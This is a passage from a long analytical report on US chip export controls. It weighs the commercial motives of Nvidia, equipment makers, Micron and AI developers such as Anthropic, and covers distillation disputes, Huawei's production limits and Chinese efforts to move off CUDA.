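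|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 8% (quarter to July 2026) | Selling more AI chips to China |
| AMD | 24% (2024) | Keeping its ordinary sales and getting licences for AI chips |
| Intel | 29% (2024) | Avoiding limits on ordinary processors |
| Applied Materials | 30% (fiscal 2025) | Equal rules for foreign rivals |
| Lam Research | 34% (fiscal 2025) | Equal rules for foreign rivals |
| KLA | 33% (fiscal 2025) | Equal rules for foreign rivals |
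| Micron | about 12% (fiscal 2024) | Limits on Chinese memory makers |

AMD and Intel earn most of their Chinese revenue from processors for PCs and ordinary servers, which the AI chip rules mostly do not restrict. So they would gain much less from looser AI rules than China's share of their revenue suggests. AMD expected the licence requirement on its MI308 chip to reduce its 2025 revenue by about $1.5 billion, or roughly 4 percent of that year's total, and it took a charge of about $800 million on unsold stock.

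AMD accordingly asks for much the same thing as Nvidia, but less vocally. Nvidia's favourite argument is less useful to AMD, because keeping Chinese programmers on CUDA would help Nvidia but not AMD, which has its own competing software. Lisa Su has instead spoken of the world adopting American technology in general.

Intel spoke out most prominently in July 2023, when BIS was preparing to tighten the chip rules. Its chief executive at the time, Pat Gelsinger, told the Aspen Security Forum that American chipmakers would need fewer factories if they lost a quarter or more of their market. This was also a security argument, because the US government was subsidising Intel to build factories at home. But it suited Intel in particular, since Nvidia and AMD own no chip factories. In May 2024 the government cancelled Intel's licences to supply laptop processors to Huawei. The government has owned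 about a tenth of Intel since August 2025, so it has a financial interest in the Intel exports it regulates.

### The equipment makers

Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA depend on China far more than Nvidia does now. Chinese chipmakers bought heavily in 2024, partly to stockpile equipment before new controls. Chinese customers spent $38 billion that year with the five largest equipment makers (the three American companies, ASML and Tokyo Electron), according to an October 2025 report by the House select committee on China. This was about 39 percent of the companies' combined sales.

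The revenue that depends on any particular rule is smaller than a company's total revenue from China. Applied Materials estimated in October 2025 that a new rule on subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies would reduce its fiscal 2026 revenue by $600 million, or about 2 percent. BIS suspended the rule the next month.

Equipment makers usually complain about losing sales to foreign rivals. If Washington stops Lam from selling an etching machine to a Chinese factory and Tokyo Electron sells one instead, Lam loses the order and China still gets a machine. The Semiconductor Industry Association made this argument to BIS in January 2024 and asked for controls that allied countries would apply together. The argument is self-interested, but it is also a good security argument, since a control that only moves the order to Japan does not slow China down.

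The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, responds to the complaint by pressing the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on equipment for Chinese chipmakers. Its effect on the American companies depends on how strict the shared restrictions are. If allies adopted the existing American rules, ASML and Tokyo Electron would lose sales but the American companies would not. If the bill also restricted machines and maintenance that the American companies may still sell, all of these companies would lose revenue, and about a third of the three American companies' revenue would be at risk.

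Equipment makers' responses to the bill could therefore provide evidence about motive that Nvidia's record can't. If a company had asked for allied controls for years but then supported them only at the level that hurt its rivals, it would be following its interest closely. Accepting tighter limits on its own machines would go against its interest. That support would be especially informative if the company also estimated the revenue it would lose, because investors could then check that the loss was real.

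The equipment makers would still want to sell to China even if a shared rule removed their complaint about unfairness. A company can sincerely argue that unilateral controls fail and still prefer that no effective control replace them.

### Micron

Micron is a useful contrast to Nvidia because it sells chips in China yet stands to gain from some export controls. It makes memory chips, including high-bandwidth memory, and controls that keep advanced equipment from its Chinese competitors CXMT and YMTC slow them down. Lam and Applied Materials, the American companies that make such equipment, lose orders under the same controls, so their interest in whether it is sold to those companies is opposed to Micron's.

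Micron also has less to lose in China than it once did. In May 2023 Beijing, citing security concerns, barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying its products. Looser American export rules would not lift that restriction. Nvidia, by contrast, needed at least Washington's permission to sell more in China.

An older case shows how easily protection for Micron can be described as a security measure. Micron accused Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese company that was building a memory factory, of using stolen designs. In October 2018 the Commerce Department cut Jinhua off from American equipment, saying that Jinhua's production threatened the long-term viability of American companies that supplied essential parts for military systems. A US judge acquitted Jinhua of related criminal charges in 2024, years after the loss of equipment had crippled its plans.

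The department openly linked a company's profits to national security. If the armed forces need an American memory maker, protecting its market can be a security policy. Nvidia uses the same premise when it argues that Chinese revenue keeps American chip design ahead. The premise supports restricting a Chinese company's purchases in Micron's case and selling to Chinese companies in Nvidia's. In both cases, the company would profit from the policy that the premise supports.

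## Do AI developers gain from weaker Chinese rivals?

AI developers are closer to Micron's position than to Nvidia's, because export controls may weaken their competitors. If DeepSeek and Moonshot had worse models, Anthropic and OpenAI could charge more for theirs. They might also find chips cheaper and easier to buy, and investors might value them more highly. How much they gain depends first on how much business they now lose to Chinese models.

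### Cheap models and what customers spend

The broadest recent figures come from Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), which draws on a September survey of nearly 400 American business decision-makers. 岳 (2026) gives the main results in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, an article in a Chinese business newspaper. Closed models cost an average of $0.70 per million tokens, and open-weight models cost $0.13. Open-weight models handled 19 percent of American companies' tokens, up from 11 percent a year earlier, but their share of spending on models fell from 6 percent to 4 percent because their prices fell by about two-thirds. Chinese models accounted for 89 percent of open-weight spending, with 61 percent for Moonshot's Kimi and 15 percent for DeepSeek.

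Chinese open-weight models therefore account for about 3.6 percent of what American companies spend on models. If these models disappeared and their users spent the same money on closed models, sales of closed models would rise by about 4 percent. If the users instead bought the same number of tokens at the closed price, sales would rise by about 21 percent. The increase would probably be closer to 4 percent, because few customers would pay five times as much for everything they now run, and some would move to American open-weight models such as Meta's Llama. Neither figure includes what American developers lose by cutting their own prices to keep customers. That loss could be larger, but nobody outside the companies can measure it.

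Menlo Ventures invests in Anthropic, which gives it a reason to like the finding that customers still pay for the best closed models. *State of AI 2026* (2026), from OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models through one connection, describes a similar split among a very different group of customers. Open-weight models handled 78 percent of OpenRouter's tokens in the week of November 23, 2026, up from 31 percent a year earlier. Closed models still accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending, implying that they cost roughly ten times as much per token as open-weight models.

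Chinese models handled 111 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens that went through OpenRouter in the week ending November 22, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Headlines about Chinese models overtaking American ones usually rely on this count. It exaggerates their place in the wider market, because OpenRouter lets customers switch models almost instantly and so attracts many of the most price-conscious buyers. Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026) reports that open-weight models handled 56 percent of the tokens on Vercel, a competing service, in August. The shift is much smaller among ordinary businesses. Fortune (2026) cites data from the payments company Ramp, whose customers include many American firms. Of those that bought any AI in July, 6.1 percent paid for a platform that serves open-weight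 models, compared with 4.5 percent in January.

Average prices also mix large models with small ones, and new text with text that a model has already processed, which costs far less. A better comparison is what one customer pays for the same work before and after switching models. 凤凰网's *狂降95%成本！美国大厂疯狂“白嫖”中国AI，背后真相却让人心酸* (2026) describes Lindy, a San Francisco start-up with 25 employees whose monthly bill for AI models had grown larger than its payroll. In June, Lindy changed its default model from Claude to DeepSeek-V4. It says its costs fell by about 95 percent, with the same success rate and slightly slower answers. Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange, made Chinese models the default for its engineers and cut its AI spending by nearly half, while its use of AI kept growing. Both companies moved routine work, and companies that saved less have little reason to publicise it. Still, Anthropic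 and OpenAI lost part of these customers' business.

The American developers have kept growing despite the losses. 岳 reports an estimate that businesses now spend $122.7 billion a year with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, or 69 percent of the market for business AI. A year earlier the three had half of a $33 billion market, so their combined sales have risen about sevenfold. Anthropic's share of spending on direct access to models rose from 40 to 55 percent and OpenAI's from 27 to 31. Google's fell from 21 to 9 percent, and it lost more business to Anthropic than to any other company, including Moonshot.

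### Why chip controls protect sales only weakly

Once a Chinese developer has released an open-weight model, chip controls cannot stop American customers from using it, even if BIS refuses every licence for China. They can run it on Nvidia chips in the United States, where no export rule applies. For example, Cursor, an American company that makes AI tools for programmers, built on a Chinese open-weight model with computing from Fireworks, an American provider, according to 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026).

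The controls can affect models that Chinese developers have not yet trained. EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Export Controls and AI-Output Rules Pressure Chinese AI Developers* reported on November 29 that Moonshot might lengthen the time between major models from about six months to a year or more, and that slower releases could help American providers keep professional customers. These are forecasts, but the mechanism makes sense, because customers pay a high price for a closed model when it can do something a free one can't, and a longer wait for the next free model prolongs that advantage.

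Controls could also increase price competition. A developer that lacks the chips to serve many customers earns little by keeping its model closed, so it has less to lose by publishing the parameters and letting companies such as Fireworks run them. If a chip shortage pushes Chinese developers towards open releases, American developers would compete with more free Chinese models, though fewer strong ones.

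A ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models would protect sales much sooner than chip export controls, but Amodei declined to support one in July 2026. This counts against the idea that he picks security policies mainly for their effect on sales, though only to a limited extent, because a ban would have angered customers and most of the industry. He also asked for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. His reasons, which Anthropic published, include that safeguards are difficult to add to an open-weight model and that the model can't be withdrawn after release. Strict tests could therefore keep some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors off the market without a ban, although he wrote that the test results should decide whether open models are riskier.

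### More chips and higher valuations

Anthropic buys enormous amounts of computing power, so chip prices affect it directly. A 1 percent price change on a $30 billion purchase, the size of one commitment it has made, is worth $300 million. Huang's estimate of a $50 billion Chinese market equals about 12 percent of Nvidia's expected revenue for the year. If Nvidia could not make more chips, fully opening China might take up to that share of its output from other buyers. The licensed H200 sales are far too small to have that effect, so Anthropic gains little from stopping today's shipments and more from preventing a complete opening. The bill to put American buyers ahead of Chinese ones, which Anthropic supported, serves this interest most clearly.

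Share value is harder to connect to chip policy but involves much larger sums. Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025 and at $965 billion in a later funding round. Chinese models were improving quickly during that time, so investors evidently did not expect cheap competition to ruin the company. But a valuation of nearly $1 trillion depends on large profits for many years, and cheap models could threaten those profits even if they take few sales now. If chip controls raised expected profits enough to add 1 percent to the valuation, shareholders would gain almost $10 billion. Nobody has shown that the controls have such an effect, but the size of the possible gain explains why a financial motive remains plausible even though the present loss of sales is small.

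### Anthropic's ties to Nvidia, Google and Amazon

Anthropic's position also has disadvantages for the company. On November 18, 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced that Nvidia would invest up to $10 billion in it and Microsoft up to $5 billion. Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which runs Claude on Nvidia hardware. It also planned to use up to one gigawatt of Nvidia's newest systems, or several hundred thousand chips. Amodei made his remark about nuclear weapons and North Korea two months later.

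Anthropic probably did little harm to its own interests by insulting Nvidia, even though Nvidia is an investor and sells it scarce chips. Nvidia had agreed to invest only six months after its "tall tales" attack on Anthropic, so Amodei had good reason to think the relationship could survive a public quarrel. The investment also gives Nvidia a reason to keep supplying Anthropic.

Anthropic has other suppliers. Amazon is its primary cloud provider and training partner, and Anthropic trains models on Amazon's Trainium chips. In October 2025, Anthropic announced that it would use up to a million of Google's AI chips, called TPUs. Amazon and Google have each invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, and State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026) describes Amazon as Anthropic's largest investor.

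Both of these investors compete with Nvidia in AI chips and need the same scarce foundry capacity and memory, so every chip that Nvidia does not make for China leaves a little more for TPUs and Trainium chips. A policy that reduces Nvidia's sales may therefore help both investors and make it easier for Anthropic to get chips. But Anthropic also depends on Nvidia, which gives it an opposite incentive, and an outsider can't tell from the published terms which is stronger.

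Anthropic does not simply follow its investors, however. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia signed the July 2026 letter in defence of open-weight models, which Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) reproduces. Anthropic refused to sign, although the four companies together supply most of its computing power and own a substantial part of it.

### Turning away Chinese-owned customers

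Anthropic gave up some revenue in September 2025. It already refused to serve customers in China, but Chinese companies were still using Claude through subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to any company more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from China or another excluded country, wherever it operates. An executive put the effect on revenue at "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025).

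Anthropic had recently reported annualized revenue of more than $5 billion. A loss of $200 million would have been about 4 percent of that, a real cost for a company that was spending heavily. But the $200 million figure comes from Anthropic and may include sales that would have disappeared anyway. Nicholas Cook, a lawyer with long experience in China, told AFP that the immediate commercial effect might be modest, because American providers already faced barriers there and the companies concerned were choosing Chinese models (Daily Tribune, 2025).

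The ban also benefited Anthropic commercially. In its announcement, Anthropic warned that Chinese-owned customers could use Claude to improve their own models and "compete globally with trusted technology companies" from the United States and its allies. Refusing to serve a potential competitor sometimes makes commercial sense. The ban probably also won Anthropic goodwill in Washington.

Even so, the ban is stronger evidence than a speech about chips that Anthropic's concern about China is sincere. Anthropic could foresee the cost, stated it and bore it immediately, while the benefits were uncertain. OpenAI and Google had the same Chinese competitors and could have adopted the same rule first. Cook called Anthropic's ban the first formal, public prohibition of its kind by a major American AI company.

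### Anthropic's position before and after DeepSeek

Anthropic supported limits on chip exports before it had serious Chinese competition. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), Amodei told a Senate subcommittee on July 25 that the United States "must secure the AI supply chain" to keep its lead and keep the technology away from bad actors. He included chipmaking equipment, the chips used for training, and the trained models in that supply chain. Fox News reported this at the time as a call for limits on exports. DeepSeek, which the Chinese hedge-fund manager Liang Wenfeng had founded that same month, had not yet released anything.

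In his testimony, Amodei did not name China or ask for any particular rule. Washington had restricted the best chips nine months earlier, so he was endorsing an existing policy at no cost to his company. But he did tell the senators that supply-chain policies would give America "enough breathing room to impose rigorous standards on our own companies". In September 2026 he again argued that a lead over China would let American developers slow down for safety. Since he had already made this argument in the testimony, he could not have invented it in response to Kimi K3.

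Dario Amodei had already become more explicit before DeepSeek's breakthrough. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed that democracies block or delay their adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. He and Matt Pottinger published their op-ed on January 6, 2025, two weeks before DeepSeek released R1.

After R1, he spoke more often and more forcefully. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) notes that he called publicly for technological sanctions on China "particularly after DeepSeek stunned Silicon Valley". A commercial motive would explain the timing, because DeepSeek was the first Chinese developer to threaten American prices, but so would fear of Chinese military power, equally well, because R1 was also the first clear sign that a Chinese developer could get close to the frontier. He also had more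 to object to after Washington abandoned the Diffusion Rule and then allowed sales of the H20 and the H200.

The shock of Kimi K3 in July 2026 is a cleaner test, since Anthropic was by then far larger and had more to lose. Amodei's requests on chips had changed little in at least a year and a half. This timing counts against the charge that Anthropic began supporting chip controls to deal with Chinese competition, though competition may still have made the company campaign harder for them.

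### Distillation

Anthropic's complaint about distillation, by contrast, came after the competition began. To distil a model, a developer sends it many prompts and trains its own model to produce similar answers. It may ask the stronger model to write out its reasoning step by step, so that the new model learns the method as well as the result. It can also use the stronger model to score the new model's answers during training. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute concerns companies that distil a competitor's model in breach of the competitor's terms of service.

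OpenAI began raising the matter privately soon after R1 appeared, according to the Taipei Times (2026). In a February 2026 memo to the House select committee on China, it accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American developers' work, Seetharaman and Arámburo reported. Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

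China rejects the accusations. When *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on R1 in September 2025, the company denied copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though it acknowledged that the web pages in its training data included text generated by those models. In testimony for a House hearing in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood nevertheless called R1 the product of the first highly publicised distillation attack. Outsiders can't settle the dispute because the evidence is mostly account records and internet addresses held by the American companies. Google and xAI have made similar accusations, which makes it less likely that Anthropic invented the problem, but all of these companies would gain if Washington acted on the accusations.

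Anthropic's own numbers also make distillation a weak explanation for DeepSeek's success. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were less than 1 percent of the total Anthropic reported. A few hundred thousand good examples can teach a model a useful skill, and DeepSeek may have collected more from other companies or without detection. But it still had to train a capable model before the examples could help much.

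Distillation is cheap for the company that does it. If each of the 16.5 million exchanges had used 3,000 tokens at $15 per million, the three campaigns together would have cost about $750,000. A developer that spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model would receive very little for helping competitors imitate it. American officials have made this familiar complaint about unfair competition. According to ASIS International, a White House memo of April 2026 warned that distillation lets foreign companies sell seemingly comparable products at a fraction of the cost, undermining the US market.

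A crackdown on distillation would therefore serve Anthropic and OpenAI more directly than chip controls do. Chip controls slow Chinese AI in general, which benefits every competitor of Chinese developers, including Meta and small start-ups. Stopping distillation protects the companies whose models are worth copying. Remedies against distillation can also work faster. In July 2026, the US Treasury threatened sanctions on Chinese developers over the practice, according to *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026). Sanctions could make American companies afraid to use a model that is already on the market. OpenAI and Anthropic have also tightened their limits on using outputs to train outside models, EconoTimes reported. These limits can hinder American start-ups as well as DeepSeek.

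The security argument is that copied models lack the safeguards of the originals, and that distillation helps China get around the chip controls. The first point is true, but a Chinese model trained without copying would also lack those safeguards. The second point is stronger, but Anthropic has described the role of chips in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In February it wrote that large-scale distillation needs advanced chips, so chip controls would limit it. In July Amodei wrote that distillation lets China partly evade the controls because it takes much less compute than ordinary training. But the controls can do less to limit distillation if it needs less compute.

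Whether a Chinese success came from copying also matters for judging the controls. Anthropic argues that people wrongly take rapid Chinese progress as a sign that the controls have failed, when much of it depends on American models. That may be correct, but it is also a convenient explanation for a supporter of controls, and it needs better evidence than the developers' own counts.

### The same competitors, different positions

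If Chinese competition determined what AI developers think about chip controls, those facing the same competitors should agree. They don't.

| Company | Main interest in Chinese competition | Position on chip controls | July 2026 letter on open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sells closed models, largely to businesses | Campaigns for strict controls | Did not sign |
| OpenAI | Sells closed models to consumers and businesses | Has varied | Signed after holding back |
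| Google | Sells closed models, cloud computing and its own chips | Objected to the burden on cloud companies | Signed after holding back |
| Meta | Publishes Llama but earns its money from advertising | Has said little | Signed |

OpenAI is the most useful comparison because, like Anthropic, it sells closed models, buys Nvidia's chips and has taken Nvidia's money. Its security language can be as strong as Anthropic's. In May, OpenAI's head of global affairs told congressional leaders that frontier AI systems are strategic assets and that compute is a matter of national security (Lehane, 2026). That premise would support building more data centres at home as much as it would support an export ban. Altman has doubted that chip controls work.

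OpenAI also changed its public stance on open-weight models within days. On July 22, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described the two companies as sharing a wary position. By the following week OpenAI had signed the letter, which Axios said left Anthropic "alone in defending the business model all three companies still depend on" (the third is Google). OpenAI's business had not changed in those days, but not signing had become more politically damaging.

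Simple self-interest explains Meta's record even less well. Llama has 7 percent of American companies' spending on open-weight models, against 89 percent for its Chinese rivals, so Chinese developers have beaten Meta more thoroughly than they have beaten Anthropic. Yet Meta has not campaigned for chip controls. The most likely reason is that Meta gives Llama away and loses little advertising revenue when a company chooses Kimi instead, so its market share is a poor measure of how much Chinese competition hurts it.

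Self-interest can explain part of the difference between Anthropic's and OpenAI's positions. Anthropic has the larger share of business spending on direct access to models, where customers such as Lindy can switch most easily. OpenAI has a huge consumer business in ChatGPT, and few of its subscribers compare prices per token. Anthropic may therefore have more to lose from cheap Chinese models. But Anthropic already held its view on chips in 2023, when it had few customers, and its founders were worried about powerful AI when they started the company in 2021. Their beliefs explain its early position better than its later sales do.

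## Does selling chips keep China dependent on American technology?

If the market-share argument is right, Chinese companies should adopt Chinese chips more slowly when they can buy American ones, and faster when Washington bans the sales. These predictions can be tested, but they are about speed, so evidence that China is moving to its own chips neither confirms nor refutes them. Dependence can mean that a company prefers Nvidia's chips or that it could not manage without them. Nvidia earns revenue in either case, but Washington gains leverage only if the company could not manage without the chips.

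### Plans older than the controls

Beijing set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014 and made chips a priority of its Made in China 2025 plan a year later. Huawei released CANN, its counterpart to CUDA, in 2018, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power. Beijing kept to its plans during those years even though Nvidia could sell its best products in China until Washington restricted AI chips in 2022.

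Chinese companies were slower than their government to try to reduce their dependence on American technology. ifeng's *DeepSeek直击核心，交出了国产芯片最需要的命脉* (2026) dates their shift to May 2019, when Washington put Huawei on a trade blacklist and many companies first saw how suddenly they could lose a supplier. Supporters of controls are therefore right that Beijing's ambition came first, but Nvidia can fairly answer that Chinese companies came to share it only after an American sanction. Nvidia still kept a large business in China after the blacklisting.

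### Licences without sales

Since April 2025, Washington and Beijing have rarely been willing to let the same chips through at the same time.

| Period | Washington | Beijing | Nvidia's AI chip sales in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to July 2025 | Stopped the H20 | No known objection to the H20 | None in the quarter to July |
| August 2025 to January 2026 | Licensed some H20 sales | Advised companies not to buy | About $60 million |
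| February to July 2026 | Licensed small amounts of the H200 | Admitted very few | Under 1 percent of data-centre revenue |
| August to October 2026 | Kept the H200 licences | Approved imports case by case | $2.4 billion in the quarter to October |
| From mid-November 2026 | Tightened the rules on data centres abroad | Criticised the new rules | Nvidia stopped shipping |

The H20 licences of August 2025 came too late to revive the trade. By September Beijing was advising companies to avoid Nvidia's H20 and RTX Pro 6000D, according to GuruFocus' *China's AI Gambit*. Nvidia blamed this guidance for its failure to ship.

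The H200 began the same way. In its February 2026 annual report, Nvidia wrote that it had earned nothing under the H200 licence and did not know whether China would admit the chips. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). Beijing relented in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each licensed company could apparently buy up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reported that ByteDance and Tencent took the first deliveries, and that most of the chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which did not have enough power to run them.

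Sales then rose quickly. Nvidia shipped $2.4 billion of H200s and related products to China in the quarter that ended in late October, according to Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026). At an assumed $30,000 each, that would buy 80,000 H200s. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as the older H100, Epoch AI's unit of measurement. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026, or 220,000 a quarter. Nvidia's licensed sales were 2 percent of its revenue, but on these figures they gave China computing power equal to more than a third of Huawei's quarterly output.

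They lasted about one quarter. On November 17, the day after BIS released its rule on data centres abroad, Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company would stop selling the H200 in China (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026).

One quarter is a poor test of whether sales slow the move to Chinese chips, but it shows no sign that they did. DeepSeek published versions of its software for Huawei's Ascend chips on September 30, in the middle of that quarter, though it must have started the work long before. The timing of Beijing's decision to loosen its import block is more informative. It did so in August, the same month that Liang (2026) reported in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* that Chinese chips still could not fully replace the H200. That fits the worry that Beijing will allow in American chips only when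 Huawei has none left to sell.

### What limits Huawei's output

Huawei's output has grown since the controls began, as would be expected if the market-share argument is correct. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026. The estimates for earlier years are too coarse to show whether growth sped up after each round of controls. Demand for AI chips also grew worldwide, and Nvidia's revenue more than tripled in the two years to January 2026, so Huawei would have found more customers even without the controls.

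Much of the growth relied on foreign parts. Huawei's main chip of 2025, the 910C, contained processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic) from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to a teardown that Epoch AI cites. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before Washington restricted it in December 2024. In Epoch AI's breakdown for 2026, about 510,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips use stockpiled or smuggled memory and provide roughly 40 percent of the year's computing power.

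Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Huawei would then depend on what Chinese memory makers can produce, smuggling, and slower kinds of memory, which it already uses in one version of its newest chip, the Ascend 950. In 2026 Huawei will produce a little under 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that this share would be around 1 percent through 2028 if Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory.

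Yield, the share of dies that work, is the other constraint. If defects fall at random, a die of area A escapes them with a probability of about

e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre. With an invented D of 0.2, a die of 6.65 square centimetres works 26 percent of the time and one of 4 square centimetres works 45 percent of the time. Huawei shrank its dies by about that much between the 910C and the 950, and Epoch AI thinks that yield was the likely reason. It gave up some arithmetic per chip in return. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, write that only a fraction of Huawei's dies and memory stacks meet their target, so the company sells many variants and pairs weaker memory with weaker processors.

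Analysts and Huawei both attribute the limit on Huawei's AI chip sales to manufacturing rather than a lack of customers, but they don't quite agree on which constraint matters most. SemiAnalysis calculated in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that less than half of the advanced capacity at SMIC, Huawei's Chinese foundry, could make millions of Ascend dies a month, which would leave memory as the bottleneck. But Huawei executive Yu Chengdong has said that China's advanced factories can't supply both phones and AI chips, according to Huxiu's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026).

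This is the strongest finding against the claim that a ban on Nvidia's chips strengthens Huawei. Extra demand can still raise Huawei's prices and help it pay for new factories, but there is little evidence of this so far. Huxiu cites a Reuters report that price quotes for one version of the Ascend 950 rose by 20 to 50 percent in two months, though mainly because memory had become more expensive.

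Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, gives an idea of the scale so far. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, part of Epoch AI's November 2026 work on Chinese data centres, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. They used satellite images to identify the cooling equipment on each building and work out how much power the chips inside could draw, then matched each building to the chips Huawei had been selling about four months before it opened. The central estimate is about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest site in the world, and the top of the range is about 12 percent.

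Cottier and Bye found only two other sites in China that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. A larger one may be on the way. *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) reported that the Chinese developer Z.ai had finished a one-gigawatt site equipped only with Chinese chips and had switched on part of it. At Horinger's ratio of computing power to electricity, filling the site would take more than half of Huawei's 2026 output. Much of it is therefore probably still empty, unless other Chinese chipmakers supplied a large share of the chips.

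### Who has the larger share of China's market

Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, said in autumn 2026 that, by the figures available to Huawei, Ascend should have overtaken Nvidia in China. He gave no percentage and admitted that Nvidia's share was hard to count, Huxiu reported. He has an obvious interest in making the claim, but it is plausible for legal sales. Fadilpasic (2026), in *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch*, described Nvidia's share before the H200 shipments as nearly zero. On the rough figures above, Nvidia supplied about a quarter of the two companies' combined computing power in the three months to October, before its share fell back to zero.

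Smuggling could reverse that ranking. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. An H100 and its share of the server use about 1.4 kilowatts, so that is enough power for about a million H100s, which would provide more computing power than all the chips Huawei will produce in 2026. The smuggled chips arrived over several years, though, while the Huawei figure covers only one. The estimate also comes from a research company that sells data on chip shipments, but part of the evidence is public. China records importing far more servers of Taiwanese origin than Taiwan records shipping there, and many of those that come through Malaysia and Indonesia cost about $400,000 each, which suggests that they contain AI chips.

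If the estimate is roughly right, official sales badly understate how much Chinese developers still use American hardware. This complicates the market-share argument, because engineers who work on smuggled chips still write for CUDA. A ban that smugglers partly evade therefore preserves some of the dependence that Nvidia says a ban destroys.

### How hard Chinese developers find it to leave CUDA

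Training a new model is the hardest work to move off Nvidia's chips. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from engineers Huawei sent, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI, which recounts the episode, judges Huawei's CANN software to be years behind Nvidia's CUDA and says Chinese developers still choose Nvidia's chips when they can get them. This is good evidence that Chinese developers are locked in to Nvidia, at least for training.

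Running a finished model is easier, and DeepSeek has managed to do it on Huawei's chips. On December 1, 2026 it released DeepInfer, the software it uses to serve its V4.1 Flash model on the Ascend 950, and said the system was already handling substantial customer traffic. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), requests in a two-hour sample averaged about 98,000 tokens, the median wait for the first word was 277 milliseconds, and each answer then arrived at about 138 tokens a second. These are DeepSeek's figures for its own service, and the system could reuse stored work for most of the incoming text, which shortens the wait considerably. Still, DeepSeek is serving paying customers on Huawei's chips, which is well beyond a laboratory trial.

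Price helps explain why this kind of work moved first. Epoch AI assumes that the better version of the Ascend 950 costs about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 about $40,000. At those prices, the B300 does 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, which matters most in training. When a model writes an answer, the chip often spends more of its time fetching data from memory, and according to their specifications the two chips move data equally fast per dollar. A Chinese company could therefore reasonably choose Ascend for some of this work even if Washington lifted every restriction, provided the software ran well.

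DeepSeek has made that more likely for other companies. DeepInfer is free to use and runs on both Nvidia's Blackwell chips and Huawei's chips. According to Huxiu, some of the software DeepSeek published in September lets programmers use the same Python commands for both. Other companies can therefore avoid much of the rewriting that DeepSeek had to do.

Observers disagree about how far the change has gone. Shan and Patel, who tested the Ascend 950, call Huawei's software "already mature and well developed" and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2028 or even 2027. Chen Jing, of China's Technology and Strategy Research Institute, told the Global Times that Chinese chips can handle many tasks for finished models, but that training requires thousands of chips to work together reliably for months. CFi.CN's *昇腾+DeepSeek实现推理平权 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026) reports that analysts expect companies to serve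 customers on Ascend and save their Nvidia chips for training.

The food-delivery company Meituan says it no longer needs imported chips for large-scale training, according to China AI Dispatch's *The harder half*. Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* treats as unverified. If Meituan is right, the failure of R2 no longer reflects what Chinese chips can do.

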